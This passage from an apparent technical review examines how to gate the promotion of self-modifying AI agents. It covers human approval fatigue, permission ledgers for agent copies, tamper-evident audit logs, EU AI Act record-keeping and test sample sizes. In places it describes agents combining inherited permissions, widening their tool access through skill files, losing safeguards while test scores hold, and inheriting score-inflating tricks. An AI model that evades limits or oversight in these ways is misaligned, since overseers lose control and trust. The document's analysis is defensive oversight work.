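Frequent approval requests also make people less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts are probably harmless, so the company also showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% rejected. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these results to promote its own automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not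 working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose.

Code review shows a similar but less certain pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Approval rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But the agents were updated during those months, and their code may have improved enough to justify the higher approval rate. The study had no direct measure of code quality, so it couldn't rule this out. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also suggest that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or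 pressure to deliver rather than trust.

Writing rules in advance reduces the number of prompts but may also reduce protection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who answered prompts as they came up approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw. In the initial randomized sample, the setup used by participants who wrote rules beforehand still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than answering prompts did.

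Most of this evidence concerns single actions or code reviews, whereas promotions can be rarer and more substantial. Users of Anthropic's agent rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, which suggests that people examine a whole plan more closely than a single command. An operator could therefore reserve human review for changes that loosen rules, add permissions or alter the gate, and rely on tests for the rest. To check whether approval has become routine, the operator could occasionally insert a proposal with a known fault, much as Soni gives the checker broken models.

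### Permissions after replacement, copying and rollback

Checking each new version of an agent separately is not enough. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to 100 units on payments and produces two improved copies of itself. If each copy inherits the full permission, the pair can spend 200 units although neither exceeds its own limit. Copies can also combine permissions. If one may read sensitive data and the other may send data outside the organization, together they could leak it.

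Their solution is a ledger, outside the agents' control, that covers all versions descended from the original. For anything that an agent can use up, such as a payment budget, it enforces this limit:

*amount spent by all versions + amount still available to active versions ≤ original grant*

If the first version has spent 40 of its 100 units, its two copies can receive at most 60 between them. When one version replaces another, the ledger turns off the old one and activates the new one in a single step, because a crash between two separate steps could leave both versions able to spend.

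Restoring an earlier version's code does not restore its authority. If the new version spends another 20 units and the operator then restores the original files, the restored agent can spend at most 40, even though the same files once came with a budget of 100. The restored agent counts as a new version and needs a new approval. Revoked permissions stay revoked, even for a descendant that was offline when the operator revoked them, because the ledger checks every protected action against the current rules. A fresh budget has to come from an independent authority, which excludes approvers under the same control as the proposer.

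Zhu and Wang prove these properties assuming that every protected action passes through the ledger and that all approvals are authentic. Their prototype made the expected decision in 32 test cases under each of two setups, but it doesn't verify who sent a request. A real deployment would have to add that check and make sure no protected action can bypass the ledger.

Authority can also grow without anyone granting a new permission. Chen and colleagues describe how an observation can become evidence, then an instruction, then a rule for the agent's workflow and finally access to a tool. EvoAgent's skills, for example, can specify plugins to load with them, so a change to a text file can alter which tools the agent can use. A gate that reviews only the new wording could miss this change in access. It also has to compare what the candidate can access with what the incumbent could, and reject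 any increase that an outside authority has not approved.

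## What an audit record contains and what it can prove

An audit record is useful if someone who took no part in a decision can check it later. Suppose a company runs a customer-service agent like the airline agent described earlier. Its gate uses the betting test, with a false-promotion budget of 5% for the whole run, and has already rejected two candidates. The third candidate adds one line to the instructions, telling the agent to open both booking files whenever a customer wants to change baggage. A complete record of the decision could look like this:

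| Field | Entry in this example | Question it helps answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent and candidate | Original version and candidate 3, with hashes of all their files, the model's name and its settings | Is the version in use the one that passed? |
| Exact difference | One line added to the first instruction file | What could have changed the agent's behavior? |
| Reason | Link to a conversation in which the agent charged for free bags | Did the change fix the problem that prompted it? |
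| Test rule | Betting test, staking half, on at most 300 fresh tasks | Did anyone change the rule after seeing results? |
| Error level | 0.42% for the third test, so the evidence must reach 240 | Is the run still within its error budget? |
| Tasks and raw paired results | 95 tasks with both transcripts and scores: 17 wins, 2 losses, 76 ties | Can someone else recompute the result? |
| Evaluator version | Hash of the scoring program, and settings of the model that plays the customer | If the scorer has a flaw, which decisions need another look? |
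| Decision | Promoted, with evidence of 246 | Did the decision follow the rule? |
| Approver | Name of the manager who authorized the change | Who had the authority to approve it? |
| Rollback target | Saved copy of the original version | What should the company restore if the change does harm? |

The hashes are short codes computed from file contents, so anyone with the files can check which version is running. They have to cover the whole version, the model, and the model's settings, because the same instructions can be safe with one model and unsafe with another, as in the password experiments.

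Raw results are necessary because totals can hide how the gate reached them. For instance, wins and losses alone don't show whether a batch counted the same task several times, as some did in the safeguard experiments. The approver has a separate field because good test results don't authorize anyone to install a change. Chen and colleagues likewise distinguish evidence that an update is useful from authority to reuse it more widely.

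*Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs* (Huang and Huang, 2025) proposes a similar package for agents that turn successful work into reusable skills. Its "evidence bundle" contains the inputs and outputs of each tool, the test results, checks that the skill accepts and returns the right kinds of data, and the version of the verifier. In the paper's small prototype, when the agent solves a task with a single tool call, the software turns that call into a template and runs it on other tasks of the same kind. It then saves the result of each test with the pass rate, the time and a hash of the template. The paper contains a plan for evaluating the design but no results, so it is unknown whether such bundles help anyone catch a bad promotion.

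### Recording the rule before the results

The test rule and the error level must be recorded before testing starts, because the same results can justify opposite decisions. A candidate with 7 wins and 1 loss passes the exact paired test at the 5% level but fails it at the 2.5% level, and it fails the betting test at both levels. An operator who chooses the rule after seeing the score can promote a candidate that the original rule would have rejected, and the finished record will look like one from an honest test.

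The operator should write one entry before the test, with the rule, the error level and the hashes of both versions, and another afterwards with the results. A date in the first entry proves little, since the operator can type any date. Sending a hash of that entry to an outside party before the test gives much better evidence of when the entry existed.

Even then, the operator could have tried the candidate privately on the same tasks before writing the first entry. One way to prevent this is to choose the tasks using a random number generated after the operator sends the hash, such as the next draw of a public lottery.

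The rule also has to cover runs that crash or time out. If a new instruction makes the agent repeat itself until it runs out of time, leaving out unfinished runs would hide the damage.

### Keeping rejected and interrupted attempts

Suppose an operator repeatedly tests a useless change, using a test that passes such changes 5% of the time. After 20 attempts on fresh tasks, the chance that at least one has passed is 64%. If the operator keeps only the record of a successful attempt, that record will contain a valid rule, genuine results and a correct calculation, and nobody can detect the selective reporting without the other records.

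Missing attempts also make it impossible to check the error level. In the baggage example, if the records of the first two tests disappeared, the third would look like the first and would appear to need evidence of only 40 instead of 240.

The record should also include interrupted tests, because an operator could restart any test that was going badly. If every test gets a numbered entry when it starts, an entry without a result shows that the test was not finished. The software that holds the test tasks can enforce this by releasing them only after receiving confirmation that the entry is stored in the log.

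The operator can also check the gate itself by retesting some rejected candidates on more tasks to see how many real improvements the gate missed. Chen and colleagues add that a series of records that include how the system chose each update can reveal drift that no single decision shows. For example, each accepted change might give stored information slightly more influence over the agent's actions.

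### Detecting an altered entry

Changing even one character in a file almost certainly changes its hash. In a hash chain, the hash of each record also depends on the hash before it:

*h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)*

Real systems compute hashes with functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A much weaker function is enough to show how the chain works. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new record and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0, and each record here is a number, the candidate's wins followed by two digits for its losses, so 17 wins and 2 losses become 1702.

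Suppose the gate rejected the second candidate, which had 9 wins and 3 losses. Someone later installs it anyway and changes its record to 12 wins and no losses, a result that would have passed.

| Test | Original record | Original hash | Altered record | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 504 | 504 | 504 | 504 |
| 2 | 903 | 431 | 1200 | 728 |
| 3 | 1702 | 719 | 1702 | 798 |
| 4 | 608 | 641 | 608 | 194 |

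If the person changes only the record, an auditor who recomputes its hash gets 728 but finds 431 in the log. If the person also replaces 431 with 728, the third test's hash no longer matches, because its stored value of 719 depends on 431. To hide the change, the person has to recompute every later hash.

Someone who controls the whole log can change a record and rebuild the chain, and nothing inside the log will show that the original was replaced. But if an auditor kept an outside copy of the final hash, 641, after the fourth test, the rebuilt chain's final hash of 194 exposes the change. That copy lets the auditor detect changes to any of the four records, but the operator can still rewrite records added after it was made. Deleting the latest records also leaves a valid, shorter chain, and only an outside copy can reveal the deletion.

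Someone with access to an append-only log's stored files can edit existing entries, even if the logging software only adds new ones. Huang and Huang's bundles include hashes of their contents, but these reveal an edit only if the auditor has a copy of the hashes that the editor couldn't change.

A hash also doesn't identify who wrote a record, so the writer adds a digital signature, which others can check but can't forge without the writer's secret key. In-toto, a format software teams use for signed statements about how a file was produced, identifies the file by its hash. A signature from the gate isn't evidence that the gate wrote the record if the proposer can use the gate's key.

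### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

To check an old record in a hash chain, an auditor has to work through every later record up to a hash they trust. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies how to use one in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The specification is experimental and covers only certificates, but notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

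Suppose a log contains seven records with the hashes a, b, c, d, e, f and j. The log combines neighboring hashes until only one, the root, remains:

*g = H(a, b), h = H(c, d), i = H(e, f), k = H(g, h), l = H(i, j), root = H(k, l)*

To prove that the fourth record is in the log, the operator supplies only c, g and l. The auditor hashes the record to get d and combines it with c to get h. Combining h with g gives k, and combining k with l gives a root. If this differs from the root the auditor already has, the proof fails. In a log of a million records, such a proof needs at most 20 hashes. The proof also lets the operator show a customer one record without revealing the contents of the others.

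A similar proof shows that the operator has only added records to the log. When the log had four records, its root was k, so an auditor who kept k needs only l to check that the current root covers the same four records. If someone alters the fourth record, then d, h, k and the root all change, and the operator can't supply a value that hashes with the auditor's old k to produce the new root.

When a Certificate Transparency log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, which works as a receipt. Anyone with the receipt can later ask for proof that the certificate is in the log, and a log that can't supply the proof has misbehaved. Browsers can refuse certificates that have no receipt. Similarly, the software that installs new versions of an agent could refuse any version whose promotion record has no receipt. This requirement would leave evidence of a bad promotion for anyone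 who monitors the log, but it would not prevent the promotion.

A dishonest operator can still keep two logs, such as one for the regulator that contains all the rejected attempts and one for customers that leaves some out. Each log can produce valid proofs, so neither group will notice unless they compare roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave its solution outside their specification. One remedy is an independent witness that signs a new root only after checking that it extends the last root it signed. If the regulator and the customers accept only roots with that signature, the operator can't maintain both versions unless the witness cooperates.

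### Replaying stored outputs and rerunning the model

An auditor can recompute a decision from the stored outputs or run the model again. Recomputing shows whether the stored outputs lead to the recorded scores and decision, and it lets the auditor apply a corrected scoring program to old outputs. Running the model again shows whether the result can be reproduced.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, software that makes stored outputs easy to replay. Each event in its log has an identifier, a type, contents, a time, the component that produced it and the event that caused it, if any. When the agent calls a model, the log stores the response with a hash of the full request, including the instructions, the model's name and the available tools. During a replay, the software uses the hash to find the stored response instead of calling the model again. A strict mode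 also compares the replayed events with the originals and stops at the first difference, which catches code that depends on something outside the log, such as the current time.

Nakajima demonstrated the system on an agent that researches three companies. The run produced 671 events and used 103 model calls, and a second run produced an identical log. Both runs used responses recorded in advance, so the demonstration confirms that the software can reproduce a run from stored outputs, but not that a live model would give the same answers. A replay also cannot expose a false response that somebody put into the log when it was first written.

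The links between events could help an operator find everything that a bad change has influenced, including summaries and skills that remain after the change is gone. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing what a bad change has affected or on testing whether the problem returns once the system starts changing again.

A rerun produces new evidence, but it rarely matches the original results exactly because the model's answers vary. If a candidate had 17 wins and 2 losses originally but 13 wins and 6 losses in a rerun, the difference doesn't mean anyone falsified the record. A hosted model's provider may also update or withdraw it. After that, nobody can repeat the original test, and the stored outputs are the only evidence. An operator using a model with downloadable weights can avoid this by keeping a copy.

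Nakajima also suggests using the log to test self-modifications. The operator would copy a run up to the point where the system proposes a change, apply the change in the copy, let the copy continue, and compare its outcome with the original's. If a run has 200 steps and the change comes at step 150, only the steps from 150 onward need new model calls. Nakajima did not build a self-improving agent or test this use. A gate would still need many paired tasks, not a single comparison.

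### Bad tests, storage and privacy

If the scoring program rewards the wrong behavior, even an intact record will only show accurate measurements of the wrong thing. In the safeguard experiments, complete records of the greedy and paired gates could have shown every score correctly while the agent lost its backup protections. A hash also can't prove that an entry was true when someone wrote it. Huang and Huang acknowledge that the audit provides no real assurance if an attacker compromises the verifier or the agent can rewrite the evidence.

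The storage needed for a full record depends mainly on what the system changes. The airline gate's package test produces 3,200 conversations across the two versions. If each takes 50 kilobytes, they total 160 megabytes, which costs little to store. Model weights need much more space. One copy of a model with 12 billion parameters takes 24 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100 rejected candidates would need 2.4 terabytes. The operator could keep only the training data, code and random seeds, but retraining may not reproduce the weights exactly. Long logs also take time to replay. ActiveGraph has no checkpoints, so replaying a run of a million events means starting from the beginning.

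Privacy is harder to manage, because transcripts may contain customers' names, travel plans and payment details. Huang and Huang recommend limiting access, setting retention periods and storing only what a replay needs. An operator can keep the transcripts in a separate database and put only their hashes in the permanent log. The operator can then delete a transcript without breaking the log's proofs, although nobody can check that conversation's score afterward. Someone could still recover short or predictable data, such as a phone number, from its hash by hashing every possibility. To prevent this, the operator can add a random value before hashing and delete it along with the transcript.

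### Record-keeping duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires records for high-risk systems, but these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set their start at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and at 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the text of the four articles in this table.

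| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, who develops the system or has it developed | A system that can automatically log events | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keeping technical and quality-management documents | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping the automatic logs under its control | A period suited to the system's purpose, normally at least six months |
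| 26 | Deployer, the organization that uses the system | Keeping the automatic logs under its control | The same |

Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. Better Regulation's *Article 18 Documentation keeping* also lists documentation of any changes approved by a notified body, an outside organization that assesses whether a system meets the Act's requirements.

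*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the logs to help identify risks and substantial modifications (changes large enough to affect the system's legal assessment), and to support monitoring after release. For remote biometric identification, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not mention rejected candidates, raw test results, hash chains or outside copies, so a log could meet its wording without containing enough evidence to check a promotion.

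aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests engineering practices that would fill part of this gap, including unique identifiers for datasets and for each run that produces a model. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even detailed system logs are insufficient when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For a promotion, this suggests recording what the approver saw and what they asked, since a name and a click don't show that anyone examined the change.

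High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly, and a self-modifying system might make such a change on its own. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly. The European Commission may also limit the duties in Articles 12, 18 and 19 for some products under Annex I where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify when those limits apply.

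Six months of logs may not be enough for a self-modifying system. If a harmful change is discovered a year after its promotion, the logs of the conversations that prompted it could already be gone while later versions still depend on the change. The operator should therefore keep the record of each promoted change for at least as long as any version built on that change is in use.

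## The cost of evidence in speed

A gate that requires more evidence makes fewer decisions with the same amount of computation. How many fewer depends mostly on the smallest improvement the operator wants to detect.

### How many tasks one decision takes

Suppose a test runs both versions on *n* fresh tasks and scores each win +1, each loss −1 and each tie 0. The average score estimates the candidate's true gain, *g*. It typically misses *g* by about σ/√n, the standard error, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If the versions get different results on 20% of tasks and the gain is small, σ² is about 0.2.

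A candidate with no effect has a true average of zero, so a test at the 5% level sets its threshold z_α = 1.645 standard errors above zero. For a real improvement to pass 80% of the time, its true gain has to be another z_β = 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. The gain must therefore equal (z_α + z_β)σ/√n, and solving for *n* gives

*n = ((z_α + z_β)σ/g)²*

In the table, each pair is one run of each version on the same task.

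| True gain | Pairs needed | Decisions per day with 100,000 task runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 495 | 101 |
| 2 points | 3,090 | 16 |
| 1 point | 12,370 | 4 |

Many research systems run far fewer tasks than this. The coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) produced 80 new versions of itself in about two weeks and tested each on at most 200 tasks. That is at most 16,000 runs, or about 1,100 a day. At that pace, confirming one 2-point gain would take more than five days.

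A false-promotion budget slows decisions further. With the shrinking levels described earlier, the tenth test has a level of about 0.045% and needs about 1,380 pairs to detect a 5-point gain, which limits the system to 36 decisions a day. Wu and colleagues advise operators to check before a test begins whether it is likely to detect a gain worth having.

The share of tasks whose results differ matters as much as the number of tasks. A change that fixes 10.5% of tasks and breaks 9.5% gains 1 point and needs the full 12,370 pairs. The gain is also 1 point if a change fixes 1% of tasks and breaks none, but it then needs only five wins to pass the exact paired test, and about 670 tasks will produce five wins 80% of the time. Much of the testing is therefore needed because changes help on some tasks and hurt on others, and because agents give different results even when nothing has changed.

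### Ruling out rare harm

If an agent does something harmful with probability *p* in each run, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* clean runs the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n. To show that a harm happens in less than 1 run in 10,000, an operator needs about 30,000 clean runs per candidate, nearly a third of the daily 100,000. One harmful run among the 30,000 raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000.

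The same arithmetic can bound a gate's false-promotion rate from its own record. In the numerical-integration experiment of Wu and colleagues, none of the 2,000 runs with the strict test had a false promotion. The simple rule gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the true rate, and their slightly wider two-sided interval gives 0.19%.

The runs also have to resemble real use and be independent. If the operator runs the same 300 tasks 100 times each, the result is only weak evidence about how the agent handles other tasks. Even a bound of 1 in 10,000 may not be low enough, because an agent that handles 100,000 conversations a day could do harm in ten of them without exceeding it. If the harm is emptying a customer's account, removing the agent's permission to make transfers is faster and safer than running 300,000 tests to lower the bound to 1 in 100,000.

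### When a quick gate makes more progress

A gate can afford some mistakes if it also finds more improvements. One way to compare gates is by expected gain per pair of runs:

*[π(1 − β)g − (1 − π)αl] / n*

Here π is the share of proposals that are good, β is the chance that a good proposal fails, and *g* is the gain from a good proposal. A bad proposal passes with probability α and loses *l*. The table assumes that good changes gain 5 points, bad ones lose 5, and the two versions differ on 20% of tasks. In the last row, a greedy gate screens each candidate on 40 pairs, and the candidates that pass then take the 495-pair test on fresh tasks.

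| Gate | Good changes that pass | Bad changes that pass | Points gained per 1,000 pairs, 20% good | Points gained per 1,000 pairs, 50% good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 40 pairs | 70% | 18% | −0.9 | 32 |
| Exact paired test, 40 pairs | 9% | 0.3% | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| 5% test, 495 pairs | 80% | 0.002% | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Greedy screen, then 495-pair test | 56% | almost none | 3.1 | 5.4 |

When half of the proposals are good, the greedy gate makes progress eight times as fast as the 495-pair test. When only a fifth are good, it makes the system worse on average. It breaks even when about 21% of proposals are good. (The bell-curve approximation behind the sample-size formula ignores ties, which are common in small tests, and puts the figure at 24%.)

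Real systems fall on both sides of that line. In Hu and Tang's experiments, described earlier, only 4–39% of rewrites after the first were better than the incumbent. The share tends to fall as a system uses up its easy improvements, so a greedy gate that works well at first may later start making the system worse. An operator can watch for this by occasionally retesting a random sample of proposals on many more tasks.

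The model leaves out the computing needed to produce proposals, which favors small tests. Under this assumption, the 40-pair exact test gains more per pair than the 495-pair test, even though it misses 91% of good changes. If producing a proposal takes as much computing as running 500 pairs, as training new weights might, the larger test gains more. With half of the proposals good, it then gains 2.0 points for the computing of 1,000 pairs, compared with 0.4 for the smaller test.

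The answer also changes when a bad change can do lasting damage. Suppose bad changes still score 5 points lower in tests but do damage worth 50 points, perhaps because the agent deletes records that nobody can restore. The greedy gate then breaks even only if 72% of proposals are good, or 96% if the damage is worth 500 points. The 495-pair test does well in both cases because it almost never passes a change that scores 5 points lower. It doesn't protect against changes whose damage doesn't affect the score, and a larger test may even pass more of them, as happened with the deleted safeguards.

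### Good changes rejected for lack of evidence

When a system stops improving, its proposer may no longer be producing good changes, or its gate may be unable to identify them. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, propose a way to tell which. They tested it on an agent that solves data-science programming problems and modifies its own harness. The agent wrote changes under three conditions: without feedback, after seeing its own solutions run, and after also learning which solutions were correct. Each condition produced 96 candidate changes in groups of four, and the gate could adopt at most one from each group.

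A candidate met the target if it satisfied two conditions:

- Its gains on tasks that the incumbent had failed raised overall success by at least 5 points.
- Its success rate on tasks that the incumbent had solved changed by no more than 50 points on average.

The gate tested candidates on 48 tasks and required confidence bounds, not just averages, to meet both conditions. Cai and colleagues then ran every valid candidate, including the rejected ones, three times on each of 56 other tasks. In this audit, 37, 25 and 33 candidates from the three methods had average results that met the target. The gate had adopted only two candidates, both written without feedback.

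One rejected candidate shows the kind of improvement the gate was missing. On the 48 tasks, it solved 7 that the incumbent had failed, but the confidence bound required 9. In the audit, it succeeded in 89 of 168 runs, compared with 56 for the incumbent, a gain of almost 20 percentage points with a cautious lower bound of 5.6.

The other rejections are harder to judge because the target is loose. In this candidate's audit, the incumbent had originally solved 17 of the 56 tasks. A candidate could gain 5 points on the failed tasks, lose half of those 17, and still meet the target, even though it would be about 10 points worse overall. In the audit, 26 candidates met a stricter target of at least 10 points gained and at most 25 points of change, and the gate adopted none of them.

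Cai and colleagues diagnose a stalled system by using such an audit to estimate a range for the chance that one proposal meets the target. If even the top of the range is low, good proposals are scarce. When 2% of proposals qualify, for example, a group of four contains a good one only 8% of the time, and a better gate can't help. If the bottom of the range is high and the audit confirms that the gate rejected good candidates, evidence is scarce and the gate needs more test tasks. If the range is wide, the cause of the stall remains unclear.

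The results of this experiment suggest a shortage of evidence but don't prove one. Of the candidate changes written without feedback, 38.5% met the target, with a 90% interval from 13.5% to 64.6%. Cai and colleagues rechecked the three rejected candidates that had looked best in an earlier audit, and only one clearly met the target.

Evidence is likely to become scarcer as an agent improves. An agent that solves 99% of its tasks can gain at most 1 percentage point. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs needed to confirm an improvement grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining gap to a perfect score, whatever test the gate uses.

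A gate can also block all further promotions once an agent performs well enough. Suppose a gate allows a candidate to lose up to 5% of the incumbent's successes and, to be safe, assumes that every candidate loses that much. If the incumbent solves 96% of its tasks, the assumed loss is 4.8 percentage points, but the largest possible gain is 4, so no candidate can pass. Cai and colleagues fix this by subtracting each candidate's measured losses instead, with a margin for error. Candidates that lose few of the incumbent's successes can then pass, and the guarantee against bad promotions still holds.

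### Keeping weaker versions for search

The case for accepting weak candidates comes mainly from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of its versions. To enter the archive, a version only has to compile and still be able to edit code. The system can start its next change from any archived version, even one that scores poorly, but it is more likely to choose versions with high scores and few descendants.

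Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the airline agent, compared this design with versions that lacked one of its features. SWE-bench contains real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages.

| System after 80 changes | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always starts from the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
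| Original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always starts from the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The original agent scored 20.0% and 14.0%. These 2025 results used models that have since been replaced, so the differences between rows matter more than the scores. Keeping weaker versions as starting points raised scores by 8 to 10 points compared with always building on the best version. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap, provided the other designs vary by about as much. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a gate that discarded every version with a lower score than its parent would have ended that lineage before it produced the best agent.

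This does not justify promoting weak versions to use, because promotion exposes users to their mistakes, while storing a version for search lets the system build on it inside an isolated environment. Zhang and colleagues did not deploy any of the agents they found. The system in the last row of the table comes closest to promotion without a gate. Each working version replaced the one before it, however badly it scored, and the system barely improved. *Hyperagents* (2026), a successor that can also rewrite the procedure for making changes, keeps an archive of versions to build on.

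An operator can therefore use a loose rule for storage and a strict one for promotion. Testing each of 80 changes on 495 pairs takes 39,600 pairs. Testing only the version chosen after a free search takes 12,370 pairs, plus the smaller tests that guide the search, and can confirm a gain as small as 1 point. The final test needs fresh tasks to avoid the winner's curse. The search also needs the protections described earlier, because a stored version writes later versions and can pass on a missing safeguard or a trick that inflates its score.

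*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes task scores from the search. Its system, ELITE, writes several changes to the same parent version, inspects the resulting code, and combines the changes that seem compatible into one new version. The new version replaces its parent if it passes automatic checks that it compiles, keeps the required interfaces and completes a short trial of its main functions. On 60 software tasks, ELITE raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took 8.8 times as long as ELITE, and the related Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3% but took 3.2 times as long. Without the validity checks, ELITE's performance collapsed.

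Sixty tasks are too few to establish that the three systems are equally good. If two agents differ on a fifth of the tasks, a test of that size reliably detects only gains of about 14 points or more. The agent also started with a lot of room to improve, and testing matters least when most proposals help. The result supports searching with few tests, but an operator would still want to test the final agent before using it.

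### Getting more from each run

A gate can save some runs without weakening the evidence. The betting test already does this by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. A gate can also reject a candidate early if it is doing badly. This can only turn a pass into a rejection, so it never causes a false promotion, though it will occasionally discard a good candidate after an unlucky start.

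Screening with a small test first saves more. The Darwin Gödel Machine first ran each new version on 10 tasks to check that it worked at all, then on 50 more. On SWE-bench, it used the full 200 tasks only for versions that solved over 40% of the first 60 and ranked in the archive's top two. In the earlier comparison of gates, adding a 40-pair screen to the 495-pair test nearly doubled the gain per pair when 20% of proposals were good. The screen sends only 29% of candidates to the full test, but it also rejects 30% of the good ones. Confirmation still takes most of the tests. Wu and colleagues needed 8.9 times as many paired tests to screen and confirm as to screen alone.

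For some changes, an operator can compare both versions using the same runs. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) studies rules for when a coding agent should stop. In 60% of its runs, one model passed a test it had run on its own work, then executed 18 more commands on average and usually submitted the solution it already had. A rule that stops the agent earlier doesn't affect anything before that point, so the operator can determine the result from recorded runs. Detecting a 2-point change this way took 56 tasks, compared with 1,184 when each version had its own runs. But a change that alters what the agent does from the first step needs new runs.

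Evaluators can also stop a test run partway and predict its outcome. *EarlyEval* (2026) does this using signals such as reference answers and records of other agents' runs. It also describes methods that replace a large benchmark with a small set of representative tasks. These methods aim to preserve leaderboard rankings, where models may differ by many points. A gate usually compares two nearly identical versions, and a predictor trained on other agents may miss the one behavior that the candidate changed. Predicted results are therefore better suited to screening than to the final decision.

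Writing new test tasks can also slow a system down. Sun and colleagues, who objected to PACE's reuse of its tasks, designed a gate called REUSE that can safely use one set for a whole run. The proposer sees only which candidate, if any, the gate promoted. The tasks can therefore influence later candidates only through the list of these decisions, and the gate divides its error budget among all possible lists.

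This protection makes small gains harder to detect. Under the formula of Sun and colleagues, with 10,000 tasks, eight candidates per round and different results on 20% of tasks, the detection threshold rises from about 1.7 points in the first round to about 5.6 points by round 200, after ten promotions. In their 200-round experiments on a program that classifies forest types, up to 20.7% of promotions were false under other gates and none were under REUSE. This strict control had almost no effect on final performance, which was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. However, a classifier can process 10,000 examples quickly, while an agent would need 10,000 conversations.

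### Testing several changes together

If three edits go into one candidate, a single test can cover all of them. Suppose two of the edits gain 5 points each, the third loses 3, and the effects add up, so the package gains 7 points. If the package still differs from the incumbent on a fifth of the tasks, detecting the gain takes about 250 pairs, compared with 1,485 for three separate tests.

Testing several edits as one package saves time, but it doesn't show which edits helped, and if the package passes, any harmful edit in it goes into use with the others. To find that edit, the operator has to test the package with each edit removed in turn, which uses up much of the time saved. When a package fails, the operator can split it in half and test each half, which works well if one bad edit caused the failure but poorly if several edits interact. Batching therefore suits small edits that are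 easy to separate later, and the audit record should list each edit individually so that someone can remove one without undoing the rest.

### More evidence for changes that are hard to undo

Rollback reduces the loss from a bad change. Suppose good changes stay in use for 30 days, while the operator notices and reverses bad ones after 3. A change that lowers performance by 5 points then does a tenth as much harm as a 5-point improvement does good. The greedy gate breaks even when only about 3% of proposals are good, compared with 21% without rollback, so a quick test makes sense for almost any proposer.

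That argument depends on noticing the harm quickly, which also takes evidence. If an agent solves 80% of its tasks and a bad change lowers this to 75%, detecting the drop from ordinary use takes about 860 conversations with each version, because different customers use each one and the results can't be paired. A service with 100,000 conversations a day collects that many within an hour. A service with 50 a day needs about five weeks, so it should rely more on testing before promotion, even if its files are easy to restore. Busy services can also give the new version to a small share of users first, which limits the damage while they collect this evidence.

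An operator could use these differences to decide how much evidence each kind of change needs. An edit to the tone of an agent's replies could go into use after a 40-task screen, with monitoring afterward. An edit that changes how the agent calculates baggage fees needs a full test, because undoing the edit doesn't refund customers who were already overcharged. If a change lets the agent delete records or send payments, the operator also needs a bound on rare harm, and should keep the permission off until tests have established that bound.

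## How software teams balance release speed and reliability

Software teams had to decide how quickly to release changes long before AI systems began proposing them. They measure both release speed and failures, limit how much failure they will accept, and try new versions on a few users first.

### Measuring speed and failure

The best-known measures come from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program at Google Cloud. ADTmag's *What 2025 DORA Report Means for Developers* (2025) groups them into throughput and instability. The last column of the table shows how each one applies to a self-modifying agent.

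| Group | Measure | Meaning | Equivalent for a self-modifying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Deployment frequency | How often the team releases changes | Promotions per week |
| Throughput | Lead time | Time from writing a change to its release | Time from proposal to use |
| Throughput | Recovery time | Time to restore service after a bad release | Time to restore the incumbent |
| Instability | Change fail rate | Share of releases that need immediate repair | Share of promotions that the operator reverses |
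| Instability | Rework rate | Share of releases that are unplanned fixes | Share of promotions that repair earlier ones |

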